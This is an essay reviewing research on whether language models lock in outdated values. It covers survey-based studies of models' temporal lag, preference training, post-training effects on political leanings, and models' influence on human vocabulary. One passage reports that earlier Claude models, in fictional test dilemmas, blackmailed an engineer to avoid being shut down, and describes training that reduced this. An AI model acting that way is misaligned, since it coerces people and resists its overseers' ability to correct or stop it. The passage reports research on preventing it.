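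The same experiment shows that later text is not always more inclusive. The association of Islam with a negative act, defacing a monument, rose from 22 percent in the 1950s copy to 48 percent in the 2010s copy. The sharpest increase, from 26 to 38 percent, came in the 2000s, probably because of the September 11 attacks. On this measure, a model with training data fixed in the 1990s would be less biased against Muslims than an up-to-date one.

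So the date of the text does affect the values that a model expresses, at least when the model learned from that text last. It is less certain how faithfully a model can express the values of a period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. The historical models did best when the researchers scored the probabilities that each model gave to possible answers. Commercial models were far better at writing their own answers, but no model of either kind was fully persuasive.

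### How current models describe changing countries

Commercial models are trained on both old and recent text, so their values cannot simply be those of one date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tried to find out which date those values come closest to. They used the World Values Survey, which repeats many of its questions in successive rounds, or waves, of interviews around the world. Their data cover 40 countries and 134 country-waves (one country in one wave), with interviews from about 1999 to 2023.

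They asked four models to estimate how adults in each country would answer ten items, among them whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, how important God is, and which qualities children should learn. The prompt named the country alone or the country and a year, and the researchers averaged ten answers to every question. They then placed both the surveys and the models' estimates on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. A country's position on an axis is

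(1/m) Σ sᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here *m* is the number of components on the axis, xᵢ is the country's average on component *i*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation over all survey respondents. The sign sᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen so that higher values point towards the secular or self-expression end. The self-expression axis has five components, one of which is acceptance of homosexuality, measured on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 3.21. If a country's average on this component rises by one point, the country moves 1 / (5 × 3.21), or about 0.06 units, along the axis. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

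When the prompt named only the country, the models' estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. That is fairly accurate compared with estimates for an unnamed "population of adults", which were 0.49 to 0.62 units away. Errors ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five largest were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

The researchers then looked for the survey wave closest to each estimate, leaving out four countries whose positions had barely changed. A positive error in the table means the model placed countries further towards self-expression than the latest surveys did.

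| Model | Average lag of closest wave behind the latest | Countries where the latest wave is closest | Share of real movement shown, ten countries with a clear direction (median) | Error on self-expression axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 0.45 | +0.043 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 0.58 | +0.085 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | about 57% | 0.68 | +0.118 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | about 57% | 0.56 | 0.000 |

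The figures for movement come from prompts that named both the country and the year of a survey. The models' estimates usually moved in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. For the 36 countries together, the shortfall was smaller, and for Gemini and Qwen it was no longer statistically significant. But for the four stable countries, the estimates moved further than the survey results did.

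Most countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model could get the direction right by moving every country the same way. To test whether the models also captured when each country changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's changes between periods. If a model had the timing right, its changes should match the surveys better in their original order than in a random one. Only Gemini passed every version of this test. The models did even worse on the six countries that reversed direction, which gave 24 cases across four models. They turned sharply at the right survey wave in seven cases, and in only four of those did they also move at least half as far as the surveys did. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe turned at the right wave but moved only 19 percent as far as the survey results.

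A second study reached similar results with different methods. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, collected 10,360 pairs of surveys in 72 countries, each with the same question in an earlier and a later year, and asked six models to predict the spread of answers for both. They measured the change between two surveys by comparing cumulative shares. For a question with *K* ordered answers, this is

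W = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ |F_new(j) − F_old(j)|

where F(j) is the share of people who chose answer *j* or one before it, and the sum runs over the first K − 1 answers. In Bangladesh, for instance, the share of people who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70.1 percent in 1996 to 38.9 percent in 2018. The four answers together give a change of about 0.25, which Saha and colleagues class as very strong. It is also another case in which the newer view is hardly the more progressive one.

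When opinion had shifted between two surveys, a model's predictions for both years lay closer to the same survey in 80 to 87 percent of pairs. When the prompt named no year, the models' predictions matched the newest survey best in only 46 to 48 percent of cases. Where opinion had moved a lot, the models got the direction right in 82 to 94 percent of cases about family and life priorities, but in only about half of those about democracy and social inequality. They were also less accurate on large shifts in the Middle East, North Africa and South and Southeast Asia than in Western countries.

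### What the measured lag does and does not prove

The seven-year lag is weaker support for the 2021 argument than it seems. The measure cannot be negative, so random errors push the average up instead of cancelling out. An error that places a country behind its latest position can add several years to the lag, but an equal error in the other direction does not offset it, because no later survey exists for the estimate to match.

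A hypothetical case shows how much apparent lag random error alone can produce. Suppose a country moves in a straight line at 0.13 units a decade, the slowest pace that Daryani and colleagues still counted as movement, and is surveyed in 2006, 2012 and 2018. Suppose also that a model has no lag, and that its estimates scatter evenly around the 2018 position at an average distance of 0.18 units, about what the study measured for Claude and GPT. The 2018 survey would be closest to the model's estimate in only about 60 percent of cases, and the average apparent lag would be about three and a half years. For a country that moves at 0.3 units a decade, it would be under two years.

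Claude's estimates also spread countries only 65 percent as widely as the surveys do on the axis from traditional to secular values, which distorts the measurement of lag. A country that has moved outwards from the centre of the map is placed back near an earlier position, which counts as lag, while one that has moved inwards is placed beyond its latest position, which counts as zero lag.

Random error probably does not explain everything, though. On a straight path, random error alone would leave the latest survey wave closest more than half the time, but that wave was closest in only about 13 of the 36 countries for Claude and about 15 for GPT. This is weak evidence of some real lag, because the sample is small and many of the paths are crooked. The results for Gemini and Qwen are consistent with no lag and a fair amount of noise. When the researchers averaged the distances over all countries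 instead of picking the closest wave for each, the latest wave fitted best for all four models. The finding that models understate change is more solid, because both studies found it and it does not depend on picking a closest wave.

Most of the latest surveys date from 2017 to 2020, while the models are from 2026. A model that describes a country accurately as it is now could therefore appear wrong when compared with an older survey. This may explain part of the error on the self-expression axis, where three of the four models placed countries higher than the surveys did. The models may be right if those countries have become more tolerant since their last survey.

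Whatever the explanation, an error towards tolerance and self-expression is the opposite of what one would expect from "older, less-inclusive understandings". But on the other axis, Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, by just under 0.05 units each, and only Qwen erred towards secular values. That axis is mostly about religion, national pride and the upbringing of children. On two items closer to the concerns of the 2021 paper, the models' average answers were more liberal than the surveys. They put acceptance of homosexuality at 4.3 out of 10 and acceptance of abortion at 4.1, against 3.6 and 3.2 among all respondents. The comparison is rough because the averages weight countries and years differently.

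Describing a value is also different from expressing it. The prompts asked, for example, what share of adults in Argentina would call homosexuality justifiable. A model could answer with figures from 2006 and still write about gay couples as a liberal newspaper would in 2026, or give the latest figures and write in an outdated way. Value lock-in mainly concerns the framing a model uses when nobody has asked about values, which neither study measured. Outdated descriptions can still do some harm. In an example from Saha and colleagues, Llama 3.3 gave almost the same picture of Canadian opinion on abortion for 1999 and 2022, although opinion had shifted markedly. A reader who relied on such an answer would think the older view has more support than it does, and might be slower to speak against it.

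### Retraining and web search as ways of keeping up

The 2021 paper's judgement that frequent full retraining would cost too much was doubtful even for GPT-3. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes training GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, from scratch on 26.5 billion tokens of books. This took eight processors 90 hours, at an estimated cost of $1,440. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, therefore needed about 2,600 times as much. At the same rate, that would cost about $3.7 million, which a large company could pay several times a year.

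The estimate uses the prices and processors of a few years later, and companies have since moved on to much more expensive models, but new versions now come quickly. Levine and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 when they trained talkie, which they released in April 2026, and by September Daryani and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.8. A new version is not necessarily trained on a new corpus, since the company can also train an existing model further. Training data also usually ends some time before a model's release. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, for example, with a cutoff of December 2023.

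Closing a one-year gap between the training data and the present would help most with recent changes. In the earlier example with growing amounts of text, a norm that changed two years ago would appear in 31 percent of a corpus that ran up to today, but in only 17 percent of one that ended a year ago. For a norm that changed ten years ago, the shares would be 86 and 83 percent. Even if a developer retrained every month, more than two thirds of its corpus would predate the two-year-old norm. To change that, the developer has to give recent text more weight. If the corpus contained equal amounts of text from each year, showing the model each text from the last two years nine times as often as older text would raise the new norm's share from 10 to 50 percent.

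The survey results also suggest that infrequent retraining is not the main problem. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested came out in 2026, so their training data almost certainly includes text from well after most of the surveys. If the models' pictures of countries really are several years behind the latest survey, an early cutoff cannot be the cause. The large amount of older text in the training data is an obvious candidate. Developers may also have shaped the answers after pretraining, and the studies cannot separate the two effects.

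Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so a model with a 2025 cutoff can report the result of a 2026 election or a new opinion poll. Search may also update framing, because recent pages bring current vocabulary into the prompt and a model tends to continue in the vocabulary of its prompt. But a chatbot is unlikely to search when a user asks for help with a job advertisement or advice about a family quarrel, and those answers could easily reflect outdated norms. When it does search, it draws on much the same web as the training corpus, including press coverage that omits or distorts some movements.

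Telling a model the date does not seem to be enough. In Daryani and colleagues' study, naming the year of the latest survey changed the distance to the surveyed position by less than 0.01 units for every model. In Saha and colleagues' study, naming a year improved 20 to 44 percent of predictions and made a similar share worse. It helped on average only when opinion had shifted very strongly and the prompt named the older year. Retrieved pages contain much more information than a date, so they could well have a larger effect.

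Researchers could test this by giving the same model two tasks, each with and without recent pages in the prompt. The first would ask it to estimate current opinion in a country. The second would ask for advice or a short article on a subject where norms have changed, without mentioning opinion. If the recent pages improved the estimates but didn't change the framing of the advice or article, web search would be updating the model's facts but not its values.

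## How developers change a model's values after pretraining

Few people now use models that have only been pretrained, because companies train models further before releasing them. If this post-training can replace the values a model learned from its corpus, an unbalanced or outdated corpus matters much less than Bender and colleagues thought.

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) lists points that researchers at AI companies broadly accept. Bowman, who worked at both Anthropic and New York University, agrees that pretrained models mirror their training data, both in explicit statements and in subtler biases. But the paper says developers have "a good degree of control" over a model's values, so a finished product need not express the average of its corpus. In some experiments, models that saw more unwanted behaviour in pretraining were even easier to train to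 avoid it later. The paper also warns that no technique for steering models is reliable. By Bowman's account, then, developers can change a model's usual behaviour a lot but can't guarantee how it will behave in every situation.

### From ratings to changed parameters

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect good answers to sample requests and train the model to predict them, much as in pretraining. Preference training follows, and in its classic form it has four steps:

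1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt. They differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
2. People compare the answers and mark the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
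4. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the software adjusts the first model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

The values are implicit in many small judgements by the people who rate the model's answers, as Bowman observes, so nobody has to write them down.

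A calculation shows how strongly those judgements can override the corpus. Take the earlier invented example, in which a pretrained model uses a newer phrase about 10 percent of the time. Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in the phrase, and a share *q* of them prefers the newer one. If training continues until it reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, then

odds after training = odds before training × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

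| Raters who prefer the newer phrase | Use of the newer phrase, stronger penalty (β = 0.2) | Use of the newer phrase, weaker penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 46% | 87% |
| 70% | 88% | 99.8% |

With the weaker penalty, a 60 percent majority of raters is enough to reverse a nine-to-one imbalance in the corpus. If 60 percent prefer the older phrase, the newer one practically disappears. The corpus determines which phrase the model uses more often only when the raters are evenly split. Real training usually stops before it reaches this ideal balance, so the figures are illustrative, but they show why a small change in who rates can have a large effect.

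In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method that replaces many of the human ratings with a list of principles written by the developer, called a constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, in place of the human raters, and preference training continues as before. Bowman points out that this saves a lot of human labour and makes the chosen values more explicit. People outside the company can then at least read and dispute those values.

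### GPT-3 with little post-training

For a short time, researchers could examine a leading model whose values developers had changed little after pretraining. In 2021, Johnson, Panai and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-3 for *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022). They gave it laws, speeches and philosophical texts from several countries and asked for summaries, in some cases for a seven- or eight-year-old. They ran each test three to five times. In almost every set of runs, at least one summary, and more often two or three, changed the values in the original text.

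GPT-3 produced a warning about a loss of liberty when given part of Australia's firearms law. It turned a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting Syrian refugees into an argument for limiting immigration. Its version of a United Nations text on women's right to make their own reproductive choices leaned against abortion. Johnson and colleagues compared these changes with the World Values Survey and concluded that many moved towards dominant American opinion. The comparison is plausible for guns, because 69.5 percent of American respondents put freedom above security, against 51.2 percent of Australians.

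The link to majority American opinion is weaker for other summaries. Only 32 percent of the Americans in the survey thought that immigration raises unemployment, and an average of 44 percent distrusted the women's movement, so majority opinion can hardly explain the summaries on these topics. GPT-3 was also bad at some of the tasks, and some apparent changes of values may be poor summarising. It struggled to write Lithuanian, and it reduced a speech by Malcolm X to a repeated line about Democrats and the Ku Klux Klan. The researchers had also picked texts that were likely to conflict with American opinion. One text whose values GPT-3 did preserve was a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of MeToo.

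The journal version of the study, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), treats the results as a historical baseline, since the original model no longer exists. It adds that UN and UNESCO documents kept their values better than national ones, perhaps because committees had written them to be acceptable to many countries. The abortion result is an exception.

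A pretrained model's values need not be American on every question. A chart in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares a model's answers with those of national populations on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. The model's answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. They were less inclusive than one would expect from a model trained on text written mostly by Americans and Europeans.

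Two later studies, both of models that are now obsolete, measured whose opinions the models resembled. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback leaned further towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people than purely pretrained models did. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey responses from around the world. All five models' answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. So post-training had apparently changed which Americans the models resembled politically, but their cultural values remained Western.

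### How far a mixture of opinions moves a model

To isolate the effect of post-training, a researcher has to hold the pretrained model fixed and vary only the post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with the poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. They kept only questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. This left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They held some back for testing and reworded each of the others in 25 ways to make training examples.

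For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which one group supplied 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the answers. They then trained three pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters on these sets. Every model went through supervised fine-tuning first. Some then went through DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. Others went through GRPO, which samples a group of answers and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. Some went through both, in either order. The researchers scored the results with

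agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the majority answer of group 1 and of group 2. A score of 0.5 means that it sided equally often with each.

After supervised fine-tuning on the party questions, the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 had Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They had identical pretraining, so the later training almost entirely determined their scores on these questions. This is very strong support for Bowman, at least on questions a developer has anticipated. On questions that the researchers had held back, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off once one side supplied more than about 70 percent of the examples.

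Training also exaggerated the majority's share of the data. If 70 percent of the examples came from one group, the model typically gave that group's answer to more than 70 percent of the questions covered in training. This happened with all three models and all three pairs of groups, and it persisted when Liu and colleagues looked at the probabilities of all the answers, not only the most likely one. The effect was weakest in the versions that ended with GRPO. It mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without that step, a developer who collects ratings from a population split 70 to 30 may get a model that is considerably more one-sided than the population.

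The study tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and a group's majority answer hides the disagreement within it. The study also does not show how far each model moved from its pretrained values, because the pretrained versions could not yet do the task and picked the first option on the list at least 94.9 percent of the time.

### Values in current models and real conversations

Commercial models go through far more post-training than this, and companies rarely publish the details. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested finished models in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as tradition, security, achievement and self-direction, and measured how far each model was from the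 average person.

People were typically 0.527 from the average. All 12 commercial models listed were further away, from 0.536 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 to 1.505 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608 and GPT-5 at 0.974. The ten smaller open models ranged from 0.410 to 1.146, and two of them were closer to the average than people typically were.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have converged on a narrow, idealised set of values. They sorted the survey respondents into five types, and nine of the 12 commercial models came closest to the rarest, the "Dynamic Challenger". People of this type value excitement, power and independence, and make up 10.5 percent of the population. Only one of the ten open models matched the same type. But six of the nine commercial models are from OpenAI, so the agreement partly reflects one company's methods. Zhang and colleagues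 also describe the commercial models as the most tightly clustered, although their table shows a larger average spread for commercial models (0.159) than for open ones (0.110).

About half of the models they examined most closely varied less in their answers than the people of any single country did. But one person who answered the same questions repeatedly would also vary much less than a country's population. The result is troubling mainly because a single model now answers questions for a very large number of people, who would once have asked many different advisers.

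The models' values do not match the average of what people have written or of what they believe, which matters for the lock-in argument. Post-training seems to be a large part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models and found that the post-trained versions gave more tightly grouped answers, with a shifted centre. The centre moved almost directly towards the human average in Alibaba's Qwen models but in a rather different direction in early versions of Meta's Llama, so the outcome depends on how the developer does the post-training. These findings do not fit well with the idea of a model stuck in the past, since excitement and independence are not old-fashioned values.

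Survey questions are unlike most requests to a model, which are for help with something. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values Claude expresses when it responds to such requests. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and removed those that were mainly factual, which left 308,210. A Claude model labeled the values in each of Claude's responses, and human reviewers accepted 98.8 percent of the labels they checked.

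This produced 3,307 distinct values, but a few were much more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Others depended on the subject, with "healthy boundaries" unusually common in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. When users expressed their own values, Claude supported them in about two thirds of cases, suggested another perspective in about a tenth and resisted in about a twelfth. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users requested harmful or unethical material.

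Claude usually worked within the user's values. An activist who asks for help with a leaflet will probably get it in their own vocabulary, and so will someone with much older views who asks for help with a letter to the editor. This makes the model less likely to impose one outlook, and it gives new norms no particular advantage. The labels also provide little information about framing, because a response can be helpful, professional and clear while describing people in terms they have been trying to retire for years.

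### How deep the change goes

Post-training might replace the values a model learned in pretraining, or it might only suppress them in the situations the developer thought to include. A suppressed value can return when a customer trains the model further or uses it for something new.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a trained preference can be changed. They trained Llama to prefer one party's answers in the first stage of post-training, then either reinforced or reversed that preference in a later stage, and tried to push the finished model towards the other party. The table shows the share of answers that switched parties for models with two stages of training.

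| Preference after first stage, then after last | Prompt orders the model to choose the other side | Researchers scale back the last stage of training | Researchers train further on the other side's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican, Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

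A reversed preference withstood prompts about as well as a consistent one, so a user would notice nothing unusual. But it was much less stable when the parameters changed. Further training is better evidence of this than scaling back the last stage, which had caused the reversal and so unsurprisingly produced large figures. In models with three stages, further training switched 83 percent of the answers where training had turned a Republican preference into a Democratic one, but only 25 percent where the preference had been Republican throughout.

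Two models that express the same opinions on a test can therefore differ in how hard those opinions are to change, depending on what the models learned first. The earlier preference in this experiment came from fine-tuning. Values from pretraining could be harder to change because they come from far more text, but the experiment did not test that.

The effect of a correction also depends on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set brought every version of Llama back to roughly equal agreement with both sides. With DPO, a balanced set left the old preference almost unchanged, and the researchers needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing side to shift it. Some versions that went through GRPO never reached equal agreement, whatever the mixture of examples. A company that notices a skew and adds balanced data may therefore find that little changes.

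Zhang and colleagues looked for the least intensive way to shift each of the ten values in two small models. A prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases, written-out reasoning in two more, and further training in another four. Only one case, the value of tradition in Qwen2.5, seemed to require changes to pretraining. These results fit poorly with their claim that models have a rigid core of values that resists correction. Part of their evidence for that core comes from a test in which models had to guess the emoji in a tweet, which has little to do with values.

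Evidence from Anthropic's own models is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which some earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The newsletter item *How Anthropic aligns its models* traces this behaviour to pretraining and explains that Anthropic's preference training had used ordinary chats, which did not cover a model acting on its own with software tools. A sceptic about post-training would expect tendencies from the pretraining corpus to appear where the developer had supplied no examples, as happened here.

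But the remedy carried over surprisingly well to a very different task. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the models faced dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In *Teaching Claude why*, skybrian excerpts a post in which Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs.

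Blackmail is an easy case in one respect, because nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong and the pretraining corpus contains many condemnations of it. A recently contested framing lacks both that consensus and that supporting text. None of these studies tested whether training a model to be fair to everyone leads it to adopt a movement's new vocabulary in a job advertisement or a translation.

Bowman's reply also applies better to chatbots than to the other systems that worried Bender and colleagues. For example, a company building a filter for abusive posts may take a pretrained model and train it only on posts labelled "abusive" or "acceptable". This training uses no constitution, and only the labels can correct what the model learned from its corpus.

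### Values chosen by a few companies

To the extent that post-training works, value lock-in depends more on what a few companies decided than on what millions of people wrote in the pretraining corpus. But ratings and written principles also reflect the time when they were made. If a company collects ratings in 2026 and reuses them for years, its models will keep the raters' judgements from 2026, even if they are pretrained on newer text.

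This makes value lock-in easier to address in one way. A corpus changes slowly because most of its text is always old, but a company can rewrite a principle in an afternoon and train on it within weeks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, are both public, and both companies have revised them. A movement that wants a model to use a new term can now petition its developer, whereas nobody controls the text on the web.

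Making values easier to change also removes a protection. A web corpus shifts only when very many people write differently, but a company can change a constitution by its own decision, perhaps under pressure from its owners or a government. It can restore an older norm as readily as adopt a newer one. Johnson and colleagues see a danger in alignment itself, the effort to give models acceptable values, because it may hard-code "today's mainstream norms" and so constrain later moral change. This is the same concern about value lock-in that was raised in 2021, except that the developer now fixes the values on purpose.

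The people who supply the judgements are also few and unrepresentative. In June 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that they could change GPT-3's behaviour significantly with a small set of texts chosen to reflect values based on American and international human rights law. According to Johnson and colleagues, 74 percent of the people who evaluated the results were white and 77 percent were between 25 and 44 years old. Because preference training exaggerates majorities, such imbalances could be larger in the model than among the evaluators.

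A company's choices about its model's values can also affect models built by others. Developers often use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated Llama models answer 15,000 questions on common sense, school and university subjects, and arithmetic, then trained small models from three families on the answers. The small models picked up the political, educational and religious leanings of the model that had supplied the answers, although none of the training questions called for an opinion. Anyone who builds on a popular model may inherit its values, even if no sentence in the training data reveals them.

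Bowman suggests that outside standards bodies could gather public views on how models should behave and turn them into constitutions, which companies would be encouraged or required to use. This would give more people a say in the decision, but each constitution would still reflect the views held when it was written, so somebody would have to keep revising it.

### Language as people use it, or as they should

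Some critics rejected the premise that developers ought to correct a model's values at all. In January 2021 the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg posted *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, a short essay on the final version of the stochastic parrots paper. Goldberg endorses most of the paper's content but objects to its focus on size and to its taking a political position without saying so. In Goldberg's reading, Bender and colleagues want models to reflect the world as they think it should be, and their beliefs are "very much north-american and left-leaning". Goldberg considers it at least as legitimate to aim for a model that reflects language as people actually use it.

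Goldberg argues that a model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise one, so it will let abusive posts through. Historians and sociologists who study a society through its texts need a model that keeps the prejudices in those texts, and novelists need offensive language for some characters. Goldberg also argues that where offensive output would do harm, developers can deal with it in the application without changing the language model. If someone is to decide which expressions are unacceptable, who that should be is a large political question.

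Several readers commented beneath the essay, denying that the paper prescribes anything of the kind. They pointed out that its section on harms is largely conditional, since it says that certain harms may follow if a model produces abusive text and people read it. Goldberg added a note accepting that one could read the section as advice to careful users, which would leave little to dispute. Another reader asked why only the critics should have to declare their assumptions, when papers that take "bigger is better" for granted never do.

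The more substantial reply was that web text represents only how some people use language on the sites that developers collect from. One reader mentioned that GPT-3 tends to associate Muslims with violence. Very few of the world's two billion or so Muslims are violent, so the model was reflecting neither the world nor what most people say about it. Goldberg answered that he had never equated web text with language as people use it. He said a model trained on Reddit should reflect Reddit, and that for some purposes this is what one wants. He also conceded that current models probably fail even at this, because they overrepresent what is common and underrepresent what is rare.

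That concession weakens the objection more than Goldberg allowed. If training exaggerates majorities, as Liu and colleagues have since found for post-training, leaving a model alone does not produce a neutral record of its corpus. But Goldberg's question about who decides has become more pressing now that companies select the values of every major chatbot. His point about slurs has also held up. It fits Bowman's report that exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining can help a model avoid it, and it suggests that developers should correct values after pretraining instead of removing everything offensive from the corpus.

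The literary scholar Ted Underwood offered a way around part of the dispute in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, a position paper for a Princeton roundtable in October 2021. He argues that these models are most useful for representing particular cultural practices, such as a style or a genre, so that people can study and recombine them. Historians usually compare partial accounts of the past rather than look for a single, correctly balanced one. From that point of view, a biased corpus is a reason to train more models on a wider range of biases, or to build one model that can distinguish its sources by date, place or publication. A model that could write as a suffragette, a bishop or a trade unionist on request would make people more aware that norms change, and would do little to lock any of those norms in.

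Tao and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 and its successors to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories, but did not help in the rest. Companies still have to choose a default. Underwood pointed out that a company that puts a model into web search has to offer one picture of the world that very different audiences can accept, without amplifying harmful biases or filtering out minority voices.

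## How model output changes what people write and think

Value lock-in requires people to adopt some of a model's values, whether those values come from its corpus or its developer. Model output could change the words people use, the style of their writing and the opinions they hold. Each effect needs its own evidence, because someone can start saying "delve" without changing their opinions.

### Words that speakers pick up

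Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for changes in people's vocabulary in unscripted speech rather than writing, because anyone can paste a chatbot's sentence into a text without adopting its words. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes. The researchers used software to remove monologues and episodes that sounded scripted.

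To find out which words ChatGPT favours, researchers had OpenAI's models polish thousands of older texts, including scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and compared word frequencies before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

People might have started to say "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for other reasons, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often they would have said it without ChatGPT. For each word, they built a weighted mixture of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, choosing the weights so that the mixture's frequency matched the word's as closely as possible before the release. The mixture's frequency after the release is then the expected frequency for the word. If "delve" is expected in 50 of every 10,000 episodes and turns up in 72, people are using it 44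 percent more than expected.

Those counts are invented, but Yakura and colleagues did find a 44 percent rise in "delve" in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 percent. When they applied the method to words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, only about one in a hundred departed as far from its own control. "Delve" also rose by about 30 percent in education and business podcasts and by 9 percent in a sample of all categories, but it fell by 7 percent in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common and eight less common, though only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were statistically clear.

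Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped to 15 percent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in the sample of all categories. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, has stayed high. People can evidently stop using a word they picked up from a chatbot within a couple of years, at least once they know where it came from.

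The podcasts cannot show whether speakers picked up the words directly from chatbots or from other people. To test direct influence, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The players then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

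This is good evidence that people absorb a model's words without meaning to, though the test came only minutes after the game. "Mug" and "cup" are also morally neutral. The experiment did not include the kind of pair that matters for value lock-in, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants", where many speakers already have a reason to prefer one term and might well resist the other.

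### Writing style

Writers differ in how complex their prose is. To see whether they were becoming more alike, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts in three studies. They gave each text a complexity score *c* and calculated the variance, the average squared distance from the mean score:

variance = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − c̄)²

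A falling variance means that texts are becoming more alike in complexity, whether the average text is getting simpler or more difficult.

The researchers first tracked the monthly variance in 80,238 computer science abstracts, 318,490 stories on Reddit and 379,583 local news articles. It declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it was already declining, but the decline became almost three times as steep. They also used a detector to estimate the share of text written by AI. A higher share predicted lower variance later in the abstracts and stories, but the news articles showed no clear relation. The result for the stories is fragile because the statistical model used data from up to 20 months earlier in a series of only 83 months. The timing fits the idea that chatbots made writing more uniform, but other changes in the same years could have contributed.

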